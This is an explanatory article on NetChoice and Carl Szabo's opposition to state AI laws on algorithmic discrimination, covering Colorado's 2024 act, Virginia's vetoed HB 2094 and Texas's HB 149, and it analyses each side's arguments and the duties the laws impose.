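# Carl Szabo, NetChoice and the opposition to state AI bills in Colorado, Virginia, Texas and elsewhere

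## Szabo, NetChoice and the Colorado AI Act of 2024

NetChoice is an American trade association of internet companies, based in Washington. It lobbies against laws that it thinks will harm online business and sues to block some of those that pass. Since 2024 it has also opposed state bills on artificial intelligence (AI), especially those aimed at companies that use software to help decide who gets a job or a loan. Carl Szabo was NetChoice's vice president and general counsel when the first broad bill of this kind became law, in Colorado, and in 2024 he argued on its behalf that existing law already governs AI. He left on 20 September of that year, before legislators in Virginia and Texas had filed their bills. His colleagues wrote the letters and gave the testimony on those bills and on later ones in New York, Connecticut and Colorado.

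Szabo spent nearly 14 years at NetChoice. He had earlier worked for a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and on copyright for the film and video-game industries, according to his NetChoice biography page, *Carl Szabo*. When NetChoice announced his departure, its president, Steve DelBianco, credited him with helping it grow from a "2-man team" into a group with a government affairs staff and a "renowned litigation center". The announcement also quoted POLITICO's 2020 description of Szabo as top lawyer for "Silicon Valley's most aggressive lobbying presence in Washington". The association represents what its *Veto Request Letter on Connecticut SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) calls "businesses of all sizes that rely on artificial intelligence technologies".

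A letter from the spring of 2024 shows how NetChoice's lobbying and lawsuits work together. Szabo (2024), in *Colorado SB 24-158 Letter of Opposition*, urged a Colorado House committee to reject a bill on age checks for social media users. He predicted that the courts would strike it down under the First Amendment, citing injunctions NetChoice had won against laws in Arkansas, California and Ohio, and its pending suit in Utah. Legislators could infer that NetChoice was likely to sue over the Colorado bill too if it passed. The bill did not concern AI, but the AI bill was moving through the same legislature in the same weeks.

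### What the act required

The enrolled text of Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* places most of its duties on companies that build or substantially modify AI systems (developers) and companies that use high-risk ones (deployers), such as an employer that screens applicants with software.

An AI system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system's output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome. This threshold is low enough that a recommendation can meet it even when a human makes the final decision. The definition excludes spreadsheets,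 calculators, spam filters and other listed everyday tools, unless they are a substantial factor in such a decision.

The act is meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful unequal treatment of people in a protected group or an unlawful unequal effect on them. This includes disparate impact, in which a rule or tool harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Discrimination law outside the act determines what is unlawful, so the act was new mostly in its duties of prevention and disclosure. A company does not discriminate under the act by testing its own system for bias, or by using one solely to widen its applicant pool to increase diversity.

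From 1 February 2026, developers and deployers were to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The phrase is open to interpretation, but if the attorney general brought a case against a company that had carried out the act's specific duties and any rules under it, the court would presume reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

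### An employer buys a ranking program

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys a program that scores job applicants and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The program is high-risk because the recruiter uses its ranking as a basis for deciding whom to interview, even if the recruiter sometimes overrules it. The employer's best argument for an exemption would be the exclusion for systems that "perform a narrow procedural task", which the act doesn't define. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a Colorado AI company, warned senators in April 2024 that employers could claim such exemptions for résumé screening.

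The vendor owes the employer a set of documents. They must cover:

- the program's intended uses and its known harmful uses;
- the type of data behind it, in summary;
- its known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- how the vendor tested it for performance and bias;
- how a person should use and monitor it.

The documents must also contain whatever the employer needs for its own assessment, though the vendor may withhold trade secrets. The vendor must post a statement on its website describing the kinds of high-risk system it sells and how it manages their risks. If its own testing or a credible customer report shows that the program has caused discrimination, the vendor must tell the attorney general and every customer it knows of within 90 days.

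Before it has to notify anyone, the employer must run a risk management programme. The attorney general would judge the programme against a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with allowance for the employer's size. The employer must also complete an impact assessment, a written review of the hiring software's purpose, data and risks of discrimination, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Applicants have no right to see the assessment, and the state's open records law does not cover it, but the attorney general can demand it. The employer must also post its own statement on its website.

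Before deciding, the employer must tell each applicant that an AI system will play a part in the decision and describe the system in plain language. If it rejects an applicant, it must disclose the principal reasons, how and how much the ranking contributed, and the type and source of the data the program processed. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. If the employer discovers that the program has discriminated unlawfully, for example by marking down older applicants, it has 90 days to report this to the attorney general.

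If the company had 30 employees instead of 200, it could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement, provided that it did not train the program on its own data, used it only as the vendor intended and gave applicants any comparable assessment the vendor had supplied. It would still have to provide the notices, the reasons and the appeal.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected job applicant could not sue under it but could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim, in which the act's presumption of reasonable care would not help the employer. In a case brought by the attorney general, a company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and cured the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. The act set no fine of its own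 but treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, so that statute's penalties applied.

### Four weeks in the legislature

The bill grew out of a multistate group of legislators who had begun meeting the summer before, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. Connecticut had a sister bill, SB 2, and the plan was for states to pass the same law while Congress delayed. The Colorado Senate's judiciary committee approved the Colorado bill 3–2, on party lines, on the day the Connecticut Senate passed SB 2, according to News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*.

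Industry groups disagreed about the bill, and it also drew criticism from consumer advocates. In written testimony for that hearing, on 24 April, the software trade group BSA | The Software Alliance (2024) called the core duties "a strong foundation" and asked for narrower definitions. The Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright and objected that "reasonable care" has no stable meaning in a fast-moving field. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the bill too weak and called its presumptions and defences loopholes. Its testimony traced key parts of the bill, almost verbatim, to model legislation from Workday, a large seller of human-resources software, and noted that the Connecticut working group behind the text had four industry members and none from unions or civil rights groups.

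The amendments met some of each side's demands. The final act omits a section on general-purpose AI models that both trade groups had attacked. It requires notices to go directly to the consumer, in plain language, in the languages the company normally uses and in a format accessible to people with disabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for this rule in nearly the same words. The center did not get independent auditors or a right for individuals to sue.

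The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records one of the seventeen witnesses at the House committee hearing on 4 May in support. Eleven wanted amendments, including the governor's own Office of Information Technology. The four opponents included the state AFL-CIO, a union federation, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. The committee advanced the bill 7–4. On 8 May the House passed it 41–22, and the Senate accepted the House's changes and repassed it 28–7, four weeks after its introduction, according to the dates in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Connecticut's legislature ended its session the same day without passing SB 2, which the governor had threatened to veto. That left Colorado on its own with a bill meant to spare companies a patchwork, the industry's word for differing state laws that a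 company must obey at the same time.

### A signature "with reservations"

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had already asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto on 7 May, a day before the final votes. It complained mainly that nobody had analysed where existing law fell short before writing a new one, and warned that compliance costs could keep small businesses from using AI at all. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, followed on 10 May, attacking the disclosure requirements. The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill* reports that the Consumer Technology Association also sought a veto, but quotes the head of the AI company Bast AI, who called the bill "pragmatic and necessary".

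Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the act on 17 May. In a letter to lawmakers, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), he said he did so "with reservations". He hoped the act would further the conversation, "especially at the national level", and wanted industry and others to use the 20 months before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions". Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, thought the signing statement "sounded more like a veto".

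Industry groups took up the invitation within a week. Sixteen organisations signed the American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). They asked for a task force and described an odd process in which Coloradans had to watch Connecticut's amendments to see what would be added to their own bill a week or two later. The complaint has some merit, because four weeks is a short time for such a far-reaching statute, and the plan to keep the two states aligned meant that Colorado's legislators did not fully control their own text.

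In an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024) on 13 June, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise much of the act. It had been law for less than a month, and Rodriguez was its main sponsor. The revisions would narrow the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones, shift the focus of regulation from small deployers to developers, and replace advance disclosure with investigation after the fact. They would also make clear that a consumer's "appeal" meant a complaint to the attorney general. That last change would have denied the rejected applicant in the example a human review at the employer, which was perhaps the most useful thing the act provided. The three officials also accepted the industry's point about a patchwork and said they were open to a delay.

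### NetChoice's part in 2024

There is little sign that NetChoice took part in the debate over SB 24-205. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the lobbyists who registered on the bill, with their clients and positions. The list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the trade groups TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, but not NetChoice or Szabo. None of the 17 witnesses at the House hearing spoke for NetChoice, its name is not among the 16 on the letter of 24 May, and no testimony by Szabo on the bill has turned up. His letter on age checks, which went to the House six days after the Senate committee voted on the AI bill, does not mention that bill.

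NetChoice may still have commented on the bill, since a phone call or private letter to a senator would not appear on any of these lists. Given these gaps, though, the objections that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others raised in 2024 can be attributed only to those groups, and it would be unfair to quote Szabo as an opponent of this bill.

NetChoice's first known signature on a letter about the act came in August 2025, eleven months after Szabo left, when DelBianco joined Caldara, Chilson and colleagues (2025) in asking Colorado for a brief pause to refine it. CCIA (2025), another technology trade group, reported that the legislature voted that same month to delay the act's start to the end of June 2026. The following May, Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) described a bill to rewrite the act.

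## Szabo's case that existing law already governs AI

Szabo made his fullest statement on AI law to Congress, about a month before the Colorado bill appeared. On 12 March, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that falsely depict real people. Szabo's written testimony (2024) went well beyond deepfakes. He didn't discuss any bill on algorithmic discrimination, but he claimed that civil rights law already limits the use of AI in employment, credit and housing. If those limits are enough, the duties Colorado later imposed were unnecessary.

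### The House testimony

Szabo's premise was that AI must obey the same rules as any other technology in its sector. A hospital that uses AI must follow health privacy law and Food and Drug Administration guidelines. A lender must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a school must follow the federal law on student records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and it had already brought cases against companies for misleading claims about their AI products. The Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, he wrote, constrain AI in high-stakes decisions "to prevent disparate impacts". He said "hundreds of laws" applied in total but did not list them. He granted that some harms might fall outside current law, and wanted legislators to fill "discrete gaps" rather than add a "redundant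 layer of AI law".

To show that existing law already covers AI, Szabo cited a hoax from January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice shortly before the Democratic primary. Pindrop, a voice authentication company, compared the recording with samples from more than 120 voice generators and quickly traced it, with over 99% confidence, to the company ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. Szabo listed federal laws that the caller might have broken. They prohibit voter suppression, wire fraud (up to 20 years in prison) and calls to mobile phones in an artificial voice without consent ($500 to $1,500 in damages per call). He concluded that the problem was enforcement, not missing law. By his own account, though, the authorities had so far only opened investigations, and no court had yet tested whether these laws applied to the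 case.

Szabo did see two gaps in existing law, both concerning sexual deepfakes, and attached a model bill for each. The Stop Deepfake CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act would make it a crime to possess or distribute a deepfake that shows a recognisable child in sexual conduct. It was a response to defendants who had argued in court that existing statutes did not cover AI-made images. The Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act would let an adult sue anyone who spread a sexual deepfake of them in order to coerce, harass or intimidate, with a suggested cap of $10,000 on statutory damages. Szabo wrote that both bills exempt satire and clearly labelled fakes, but in the attached text only the second does. Both shield online platforms from liability for what their users post, which would clearly benefit the internet companies NetChoice represents.

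He then criticised vague definitions. An Iowa bill, House File 2549, would have required a disclaimer on political material generated with AI, with penalties of up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. It defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Szabo argued that this could cover automatic cropping or colour correction, so that a truthful advertisement showing a candidate in front of a green screen would have to carry a label that amounted to "fake". The example is a stretch, since few people would say that AI "generated" a photograph because software had cropped it. But the threat of jail would give campaign workers reason to label everything, and voters could then no longer use the label to tell which material was generated with AI.

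Szabo cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses, as an example of a flawed bill that legislators fixed. The first draft could have made a fan liable for posting a concert photograph. Legislators then added a requirement of guilty intent and limited the bill to commercial misuse, and Szabo praised the result.

Szabo called Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI unconstitutional. He argued that only Congress could make such rules and that the order breached the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. He did not say which provisions went too far, which makes the claim hard to assess. President Trump later rescinded the order, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) in its *Federal Legislative Update* (2025). NetChoice's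 *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of statements on its website, includes one applauding the orders Trump issued on his first day back in office to roll back regulation. That is consistent with Szabo's position, because withdrawing a rule does not take away Congress's power to make one. NetChoice's approval of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is harder to reconcile with his position, although NetChoice (2026) still wanted the FTC to advise Congress on a national statutory framework.

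The testimony closed with principles for companies to adopt voluntarily. Organisations "should commit to disclosing when AI is being used and for what purposes", Szabo wrote, and where AI materially shapes an outcome for a consumer, some account of the key factors "may be warranted". These are close to the notices that Colorado would require two months later, so the dispute over disclosure is largely about whether it should be compulsory. He also asked Congress for a privacy statute that would preempt state privacy laws. He warned that efforts to "root out bias" could entrench one party's worldview, and preferred competition between AI products as the remedy. Competition may well serve a person choosing a chatbot, but it is less clear how it would help a job applicant, who doesn't choose the software that an employer uses to rank her.

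### An applicant who never learns of the software

Discrimination law already forbids the Denver employer in the earlier example from marking down older applicants, whether a person or a ranking program does it. Szabo's argument holds to this extent, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), one of the bill's main critics from the civil liberties side, accepted much of it. CDT told Connecticut legislators in February 2024 that "many existing laws already protect workers' and consumers' rights". In *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024), the group asked them to delete the bill's new definition of algorithmic discrimination and refer to the state's existing discrimination law instead.

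But somebody has to bring the claim. The New Hampshire voters heard the fake Biden, while a rejected applicant may get only a short email or nothing at all. People "frequently do not know when AI is evaluating them", CDT wrote, and without notice they cannot use the rights they have.

Even an applicant who suspects discrimination would struggle to prove it. CDT explained that under federal employment law, a worker can begin a disparate impact case by showing that an employer's selection practice harms a protected group in a specific job. The employer must then show that the practice is related to that job and consistent with business necessity. An applicant who doesn't know about the program cannot identify the practice, and she has no data on how it scored everyone else. With a notice, she would know that the program exists. An impact assessment would require the employer to look for harm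 to protected groups in data that only the employer and the vendor hold.

CDT wanted both duties to be stronger than in the Connecticut draft. Companies would have to state in the notice which personal characteristics the system measures and how, and explain each decision within 14 days. They could not use a tool whose output they could not explain. CDT wanted outsiders to carry out the assessments because vendors had published misleading ones, some with seemingly cherry-picked data and others by auditors with only partial access. Before using a system, an employer would have to reduce any risk of discrimination it had found, which the draft did not require.

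Thirteen labour, consumer and civil rights groups, among them the Colorado AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and CDT, made a related case to Colorado policymakers in a set of slides titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They argued that companies have good reasons to hide such software, because people dislike it, disclosure invites attention from regulators, and secrecy conceals the fact that a tool doesn't work. There is survey evidence of this dislike. In a Consumer Reports poll cited by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group, 72% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with AI playing a part in job interviews.

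The advocates' main evidence came from New York City, which requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software and to notify applicants. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found that fewer than 20 had posted the audits or notices, according to EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025). The law covers only software that replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. The figure is therefore not a compliance rate, since nobody outside these companies knows how many of them used such software. The advocates objected to this lack of information, which the coalition called a catch-22 because once a company decides privately that it need not disclose a system, no outsider knows enough to challenge the decision.

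Szabo's own examples strengthen the case for notice. The credit laws he named forbid unfair treatment and also require lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The Colorado coalition said such disclosure laws arose mainly because people had lost opportunities through wrong information or flawed inferences. In lending, existing law does much of what Szabo said it does, partly by imposing the kind of duty that Colorado wanted to extend to employers and landlords.

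NetChoice's reply, as Szabo put it in 2024, was to enforce existing law vigorously and leave disclosure to voluntary commitments. The association has kept to that position. In March 2026 NetChoice (2026) urged a Connecticut committee not to enact "duplicative, prescriptive mandates", and two months later, in its veto request, NetChoice (2026) again called the bill's requirements duplicative. That description is accurate for a second ban on discrimination but not for a notice that no other law requires. Vigorous enforcement does not make up for the lack of notices either, because a regulator who receives no complaints must guess which employers to investigate. And if so few New York employers posted notices when the law required them, a voluntary commitment is unlikely to produce more.

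Industry's better argument is the cost of compliance, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce stressed when it asked Polis for a veto. The Denver employer would have to write its yearly assessment even if nothing had gone wrong. That is a reason to trim the paperwork and keep the notices. Trimming would have a drawback, though, because the assessment is the only duty that requires an employer to look for patterns no single applicant can see.

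### Cropped photographs and high-risk systems

The Iowa bill worried Szabo because it attached a criminal penalty to a very broad definition of AI. Colorado's act also defines AI broadly, but as the coalition pointed out, the plain term "artificial intelligence system" matters in only one provision, which requires a company to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI when this isn't obvious. The expensive duties apply only to high-risk systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. Software that crops a candidate's photograph does neither, so it would fall outside those duties even without the act's list of excluded everyday tools. The act comes fairly close to following Szabo's advice to legislators to regulate "specific behaviors and outcomes rather than broad categories of tools".

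His objection, as he stated it, therefore does not cover the Colorado act, and he did not try to apply it there. But a narrower version of it does apply. An employer whose recruiter glances at a score and then reads the whole application may not know whether the score was a substantial factor. EPIC cited research showing that automated recommendations sway people more than they realise, so even the recruiter may misjudge the score's influence.

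The act's critics on the other side also disliked the vague wording, because they feared it would let companies escape regulation. ACLU of Colorado's *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), a slide presentation, lists the exclusion for a "narrow procedural task" under the heading "Loopholes in Definitions". EPIC found the same phrase in Connecticut's 2025 bill and warned that a company might apply it even to setting the price of insurance. Connecticut's 2024 draft set a higher threshold, covering only systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. CDT predicted that vendors would avoid coverage by putting a disclaimer in their marketing, and that employers would do so by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

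These uncertainties are real, and a small company could spend money on lawyers to resolve them. But they concern borderline uses of software in areas such as hiring and lending, not green screens. The act also let the attorney general issue rules that could have clarified which uses it covered.

### Texas, the FCC and Wisconsin

Szabo is on record as testifying about AI to only one state legislature in 2024, that of Texas, and the subject was again deepfakes. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) for 6 June lists him as speaking neither for nor against a bill, under the title "Stopping AI Predators". The Texas Senate Committee on Criminal Justice's *Minutes* (2024) describe the topic as the use of deepfakes and AI to harm or exploit children. When another Texas Senate committee held a general hearing on AI in August, the Texas Legislature's witness list included BSA, TechNet and Consumer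 Reports but nobody from NetChoice. No testimony by Szabo on the AI bills in Connecticut or Virginia has turned up, although CCIA (2024) raised concerns about Connecticut's SB 2 that February.

On 25 August, Szabo reused most of his House testimony in comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had proposed disclosure rules for AI in political advertising. He also repeated the wrong year for the New Hampshire hoax, 2023. Szabo (2024), in *Comments on FCC Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, applied the green-screen example to the FCC's definition and extended his complaint about the Biden order to agencies, arguing that rules on AI should come from Congress. One sentence reads "Texas should address the gaps", where the House version had "Congress", most likely because he had adapted the text for the Texas hearing in between.

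NetChoice kept using the text after Szabo left. Wisconsin's lobbying register shows that his registration for NetChoice ended on 4 October. Eleven days later Bartlett Cleland, NetChoice's new general counsel, testified to a Wisconsin legislative study committee on AI regulation. Cleland (2024) repeated whole passages almost word for word: the sector laws, the civil rights statutes, the warning against a redundant layer of law, both model bills and the voluntary principles. He left out the robocall, the Iowa bill and Biden's order. He praised Wisconsin for already legislating against both kinds of sexual deepfake, and NetChoice (2024) recommended the state's gap-filling approach as a model for others.

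Cleland's main addition was to divide AI into three levels. The first, machine learning, finds patterns in data and, he said, has been in use for more than 70 years. The second, generative AI such as ChatGPT or Claude, creates new content on request. The third, artificial general intelligence, would match or surpass human cognitive abilities, and he called it "merely science fiction". That remark is harder to defend two years later, now that AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The first level matters most for bills on algorithmic discrimination, since a program that scores applicants or borrowers may use nothing newer than machine learning.

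He also told the committee that software can already detect the use of AI, and cited this as proof that the market solves such problems without heavy regulation. The detectors he described examine sentences, word choice or images. They might help a teacher check a suspicious essay, but a rejected job applicant has no text or image to test. Cleland was more open to legislation on privacy. He acknowledged concern about the personal data AI systems use, and called a Wisconsin privacy bill that had passed the lower house but failed in the Senate "an important step".

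## A veto in Virginia, a narrower law in Texas and New York's RAISE Act, 2025

Virginia nearly became the second state with a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. In February 2025 its legislature passed House Bill 2094, sponsored by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democratic delegate. The vote was 21–19 in the Senate and 51–47 in the House, according to Andrews in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. NetChoice asked the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, to veto the bill, and he did so on 24 March.

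### How much the software had to decide

The final text of the bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), broadly follows Colorado's act, with similar duties for developers and deployers and enforcement by the attorney general alone. The two differ mainly in which systems they cover.

Colorado's act covers output that merely assists in a decision and can alter it. Virginia's bill also required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, which it defined, in essence, as using the output without human involvement or meaningful human consideration. This wording can be read in two ways. If both had to be missing, any human involvement would exempt the software, even that of a recruiter who approved every rejection without looking at it. If it was enough for one to be missing, such approval would not exempt it. The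 second reading is more plausible. Under the first, the mention of meaningful consideration adds nothing, because nobody can give a decision meaningful consideration without being involved in it. The bill also required courts to construe its protections broadly. But until a court ruled on the point, companies could have relied on the first reading.

On either reading, the bill would have missed many ordinary uses of hiring software. Suppose the Denver employer from the earlier example were in Richmond, and its recruiter read the applications alongside the ranking and sometimes overruled it. The program would probably not be high-risk under the Virginia bill, though it would be in Colorado. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that a system might also escape the bill if its developer had not meant it for high-risk decisions, even if a deployer used it for them. The bill also excluded systems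 intended for a "preparatory task" to an assessment, and a vendor could say that ranking applicants before a human chooses whom to interview is such a task.

Unlike Colorado's, Virginia's list of consequential decisions included parole, probation and marital status. But a deployer had to be a "person" doing business in the state, and the bill's definition of a person excluded governments, so a parole board would have had no duties under it. The bill's definition of a consumer also left out anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", although access to employment was one of the listed decisions. An employer could have argued that this excluded every job applicant, but a court would probably have disagreed, since there would then have been little point in listing employment.

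Banks and insurers under qualifying supervision by other regulators were largely exempt, as were telehealth providers and some uses of AI by other health care organisations. A rejected applicant could demand reasons, correct her data and appeal only if the employer had used personal data she had not supplied herself, so an applicant whose résumé was all the software scored had none of these rights.

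The bill was stricter than Colorado's act in two respects. It had no exemption for small businesses, as Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes, whereas Colorado exempted many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the risk programme and the assessment. It also required deployers that used a high-risk system to interact with people to tell them which personal characteristics the system measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked Connecticut to require much the same notice a year earlier.

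An earlier committee draft, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), was stricter. A court would have presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care only if an independent auditor from the attorney general's list had checked the system for bias. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote. Business was not united against the amended bill. Andrews reported that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a committee they supported it.

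### NetChoice's letter and the comparison with Europe

NetChoice's short published summary of its veto letter names no signatory, but Szabo had left about five months before the bill passed, so his former colleagues wrote the letter. NetChoice praised a recent report by a bipartisan task force on AI in the US House of Representatives, which it said called for a balance between innovation and guardrails. It argued that HB 2094 took "the opposite approach" and adopted a restrictive model from the European Union (EU) that had "proven detrimental to technological advancement and economic growth". The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, also wrote to Youngkin to ask for a veto and had also likened the bill to European regulation.

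The charge is partly true. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the EU's AI Act for the European Parliament, compared the two texts in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. She found that both sort AI systems by risk and that Virginia's drafters had plainly borrowed some European language. The closest match was in the exceptions to the high-risk category, where both texts list the same four kinds of task, including preparatory tasks. Virginia's bill, like the EU act, also treated companies that followed recognised standards as meeting the related requirements.

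But most of the borrowed language favoured companies. The exclusions narrowed the bill, and the standards gave companies a simpler way to comply. The drafters also appear to have copied the rules for labelling AI-generated content, but in the final bill these applied only to generative systems that were also high-risk, so images from an ordinary generator would not have needed labels.

The duties were very different. The EU act is a product safety law that requires every high-risk system to meet technical requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Virginia's HB 2094 regulated companies' conduct and mostly required them to assess and disclose. The EU act also bans some uses of AI, which HB 2094 did not. A company that breaks the European rules for high-risk systems faces fines of up to €15 million. HB 2094 set a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation,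 or $10,000 if the violation was wilful, plus legal costs, and the attorney general could first give the company 45 days to fix the violation. Caroli concluded that the bill was not a version of the EU act, and the difference in penalties alone makes that hard to dispute.

NetChoice's claim about economic damage is even weaker if NetChoice meant the AI Act. In March 2025 that act's main duties for high-risk systems were more than a year from taking effect, so there was no record of how they worked. NetChoice may have had older European laws in mind, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It is reasonable to ask whether that law has slowed growth, but its effects would be weak evidence about a bill with such different duties and penalties.

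### Youngkin's reasons

In *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), Youngkin wrote that many laws already protect consumers against discrimination and misuse of their data. He argued that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry and would burden small firms without large legal departments the most. He feared that the bill would cost Virginia jobs and investment, but he did not mention Europe.

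These reasons are closest to those of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which had asked for a veto on 19 February. The Chamber wanted lawmakers to rely on existing law first, and said nobody had properly analysed the bill's effect on smaller businesses. Youngkin may also have read NetChoice's letter, but he could have written his message without it. The politics also favoured a veto. President Trump had made removing barriers to AI a federal priority in January, and the bill had passed along party lines, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push*.

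Youngkin's best point was that a company with ten employees would have had the same duties as one with ten thousand. Caroli, who thought the bill light by European standards, also criticised it for putting more of the burden on deployers than on developers, although deployers are usually smaller and know less about AI. But Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments, and an exemption like Colorado's would have met much of the objection about small firms. Like Szabo's, his appeal to existing law is weak when applicants don't know about the software. Youngkin also cited his executive order on AI, but it governs state agencies, not private employers.

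Some advocates of regulation also welcomed the veto, because they thought the bill was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), its law fellow Kara Williams said the bill had "too many loopholes and exemptions" to protect Virginians. Consumer Reports took a similar view. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of generative AI, supported the bill and thought its duties for deployers were reasonable in practice.

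The two sides' complaints are hard to reconcile. If most employers could avoid the bill by having someone review the software's output, few of them would have had to pay for full compliance. Some would still have needed a lawyer to confirm that they were exempt, since the bill put the burden of proving most exemptions on the company, but that would have cost less than the industry described.

### $30 million or $290 million

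The larger of the two published estimates of the bill's compliance cost, $290 million, comes from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had also opposed Colorado's act. CIO Dive dates the group's analysis to February 2025. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, repeated the figure in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), a Cardinal News opinion article that urged Youngkin to veto the bill. His claim that every model update would add to the cost overstates the bill, which required a new impact assessment only before a deployer used a "significant update" to make consequential decisions. It would have been fairer to object that the final text left that term undefined, although the January draft had defined it.

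The smaller figure has no clear source. The law firm Ogletree Deakins wrote that "industry analysts" expected the bill to cost AI developers nearly $30 million, but did not name them. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gives the same number next to an account of Youngkin's message, and a reader could easily mistake it for his, but the message contains no cost estimate. The smaller number may cover developers alone, while Kovacevich's covers "AI stakeholders" generally, or someone may have dropped a digit. Without a published calculation, it isn't reliable evidence. The $290 million figure comes from Kovacevich, who was campaigning against the bill.

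The cost to the state is better documented. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget reported that the attorney general's office would need three more staff, at $425,475 a year.

The House sustained the veto on 2 April 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill history. Maldonado had said she was prepared to reintroduce the bill the next year. A Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but Virginia still had no comparable law that October, when the legislature's audit commission made recommendations on AI regulation. Cliff Hayes, a member of the House of Delegates, predicted that the state would regulate AI in 2027, Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate*.

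### Texas abandons the Colorado model

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed House Bill 1709 (HB 1709) in December 2024. Like Colorado's act, it would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments by deployers and notices to consumers. In March 2025 he dropped it and filed House Bill 149 (HB 149), which kept the name Texas Responsible AI Governance Act but little of the first bill's structure. According to Pluribus News, the new bill dealt mainly with the state government's own use of AI, and with preventing AI systems from discriminating by political viewpoint or inciting crime.

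NetChoice opposed the bill even though it no longer required private employers to look for discrimination. Kim Miller of MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in a post quoted by CIO Dive that the bill placed no requirement on anyone "to actively ensure that AI is not producing discriminatory effects".

In its testimony to a Texas House committee, NetChoice accepted a few parts of HB 149, including limits on government abuse of AI and a narrow provision against child sexual abuse material. The second is consistent with Szabo's 2024 proposal for a law on sexual deepfakes of children. But NetChoice saw "a few fatal flaws" in the bill. It said the clause on political viewpoints repeated an earlier Texas law on social media, and the unclear definition of "intent" would make AI companies liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. It also warned of a growing patchwork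 of state laws while the Trump administration was still developing a federal policy.

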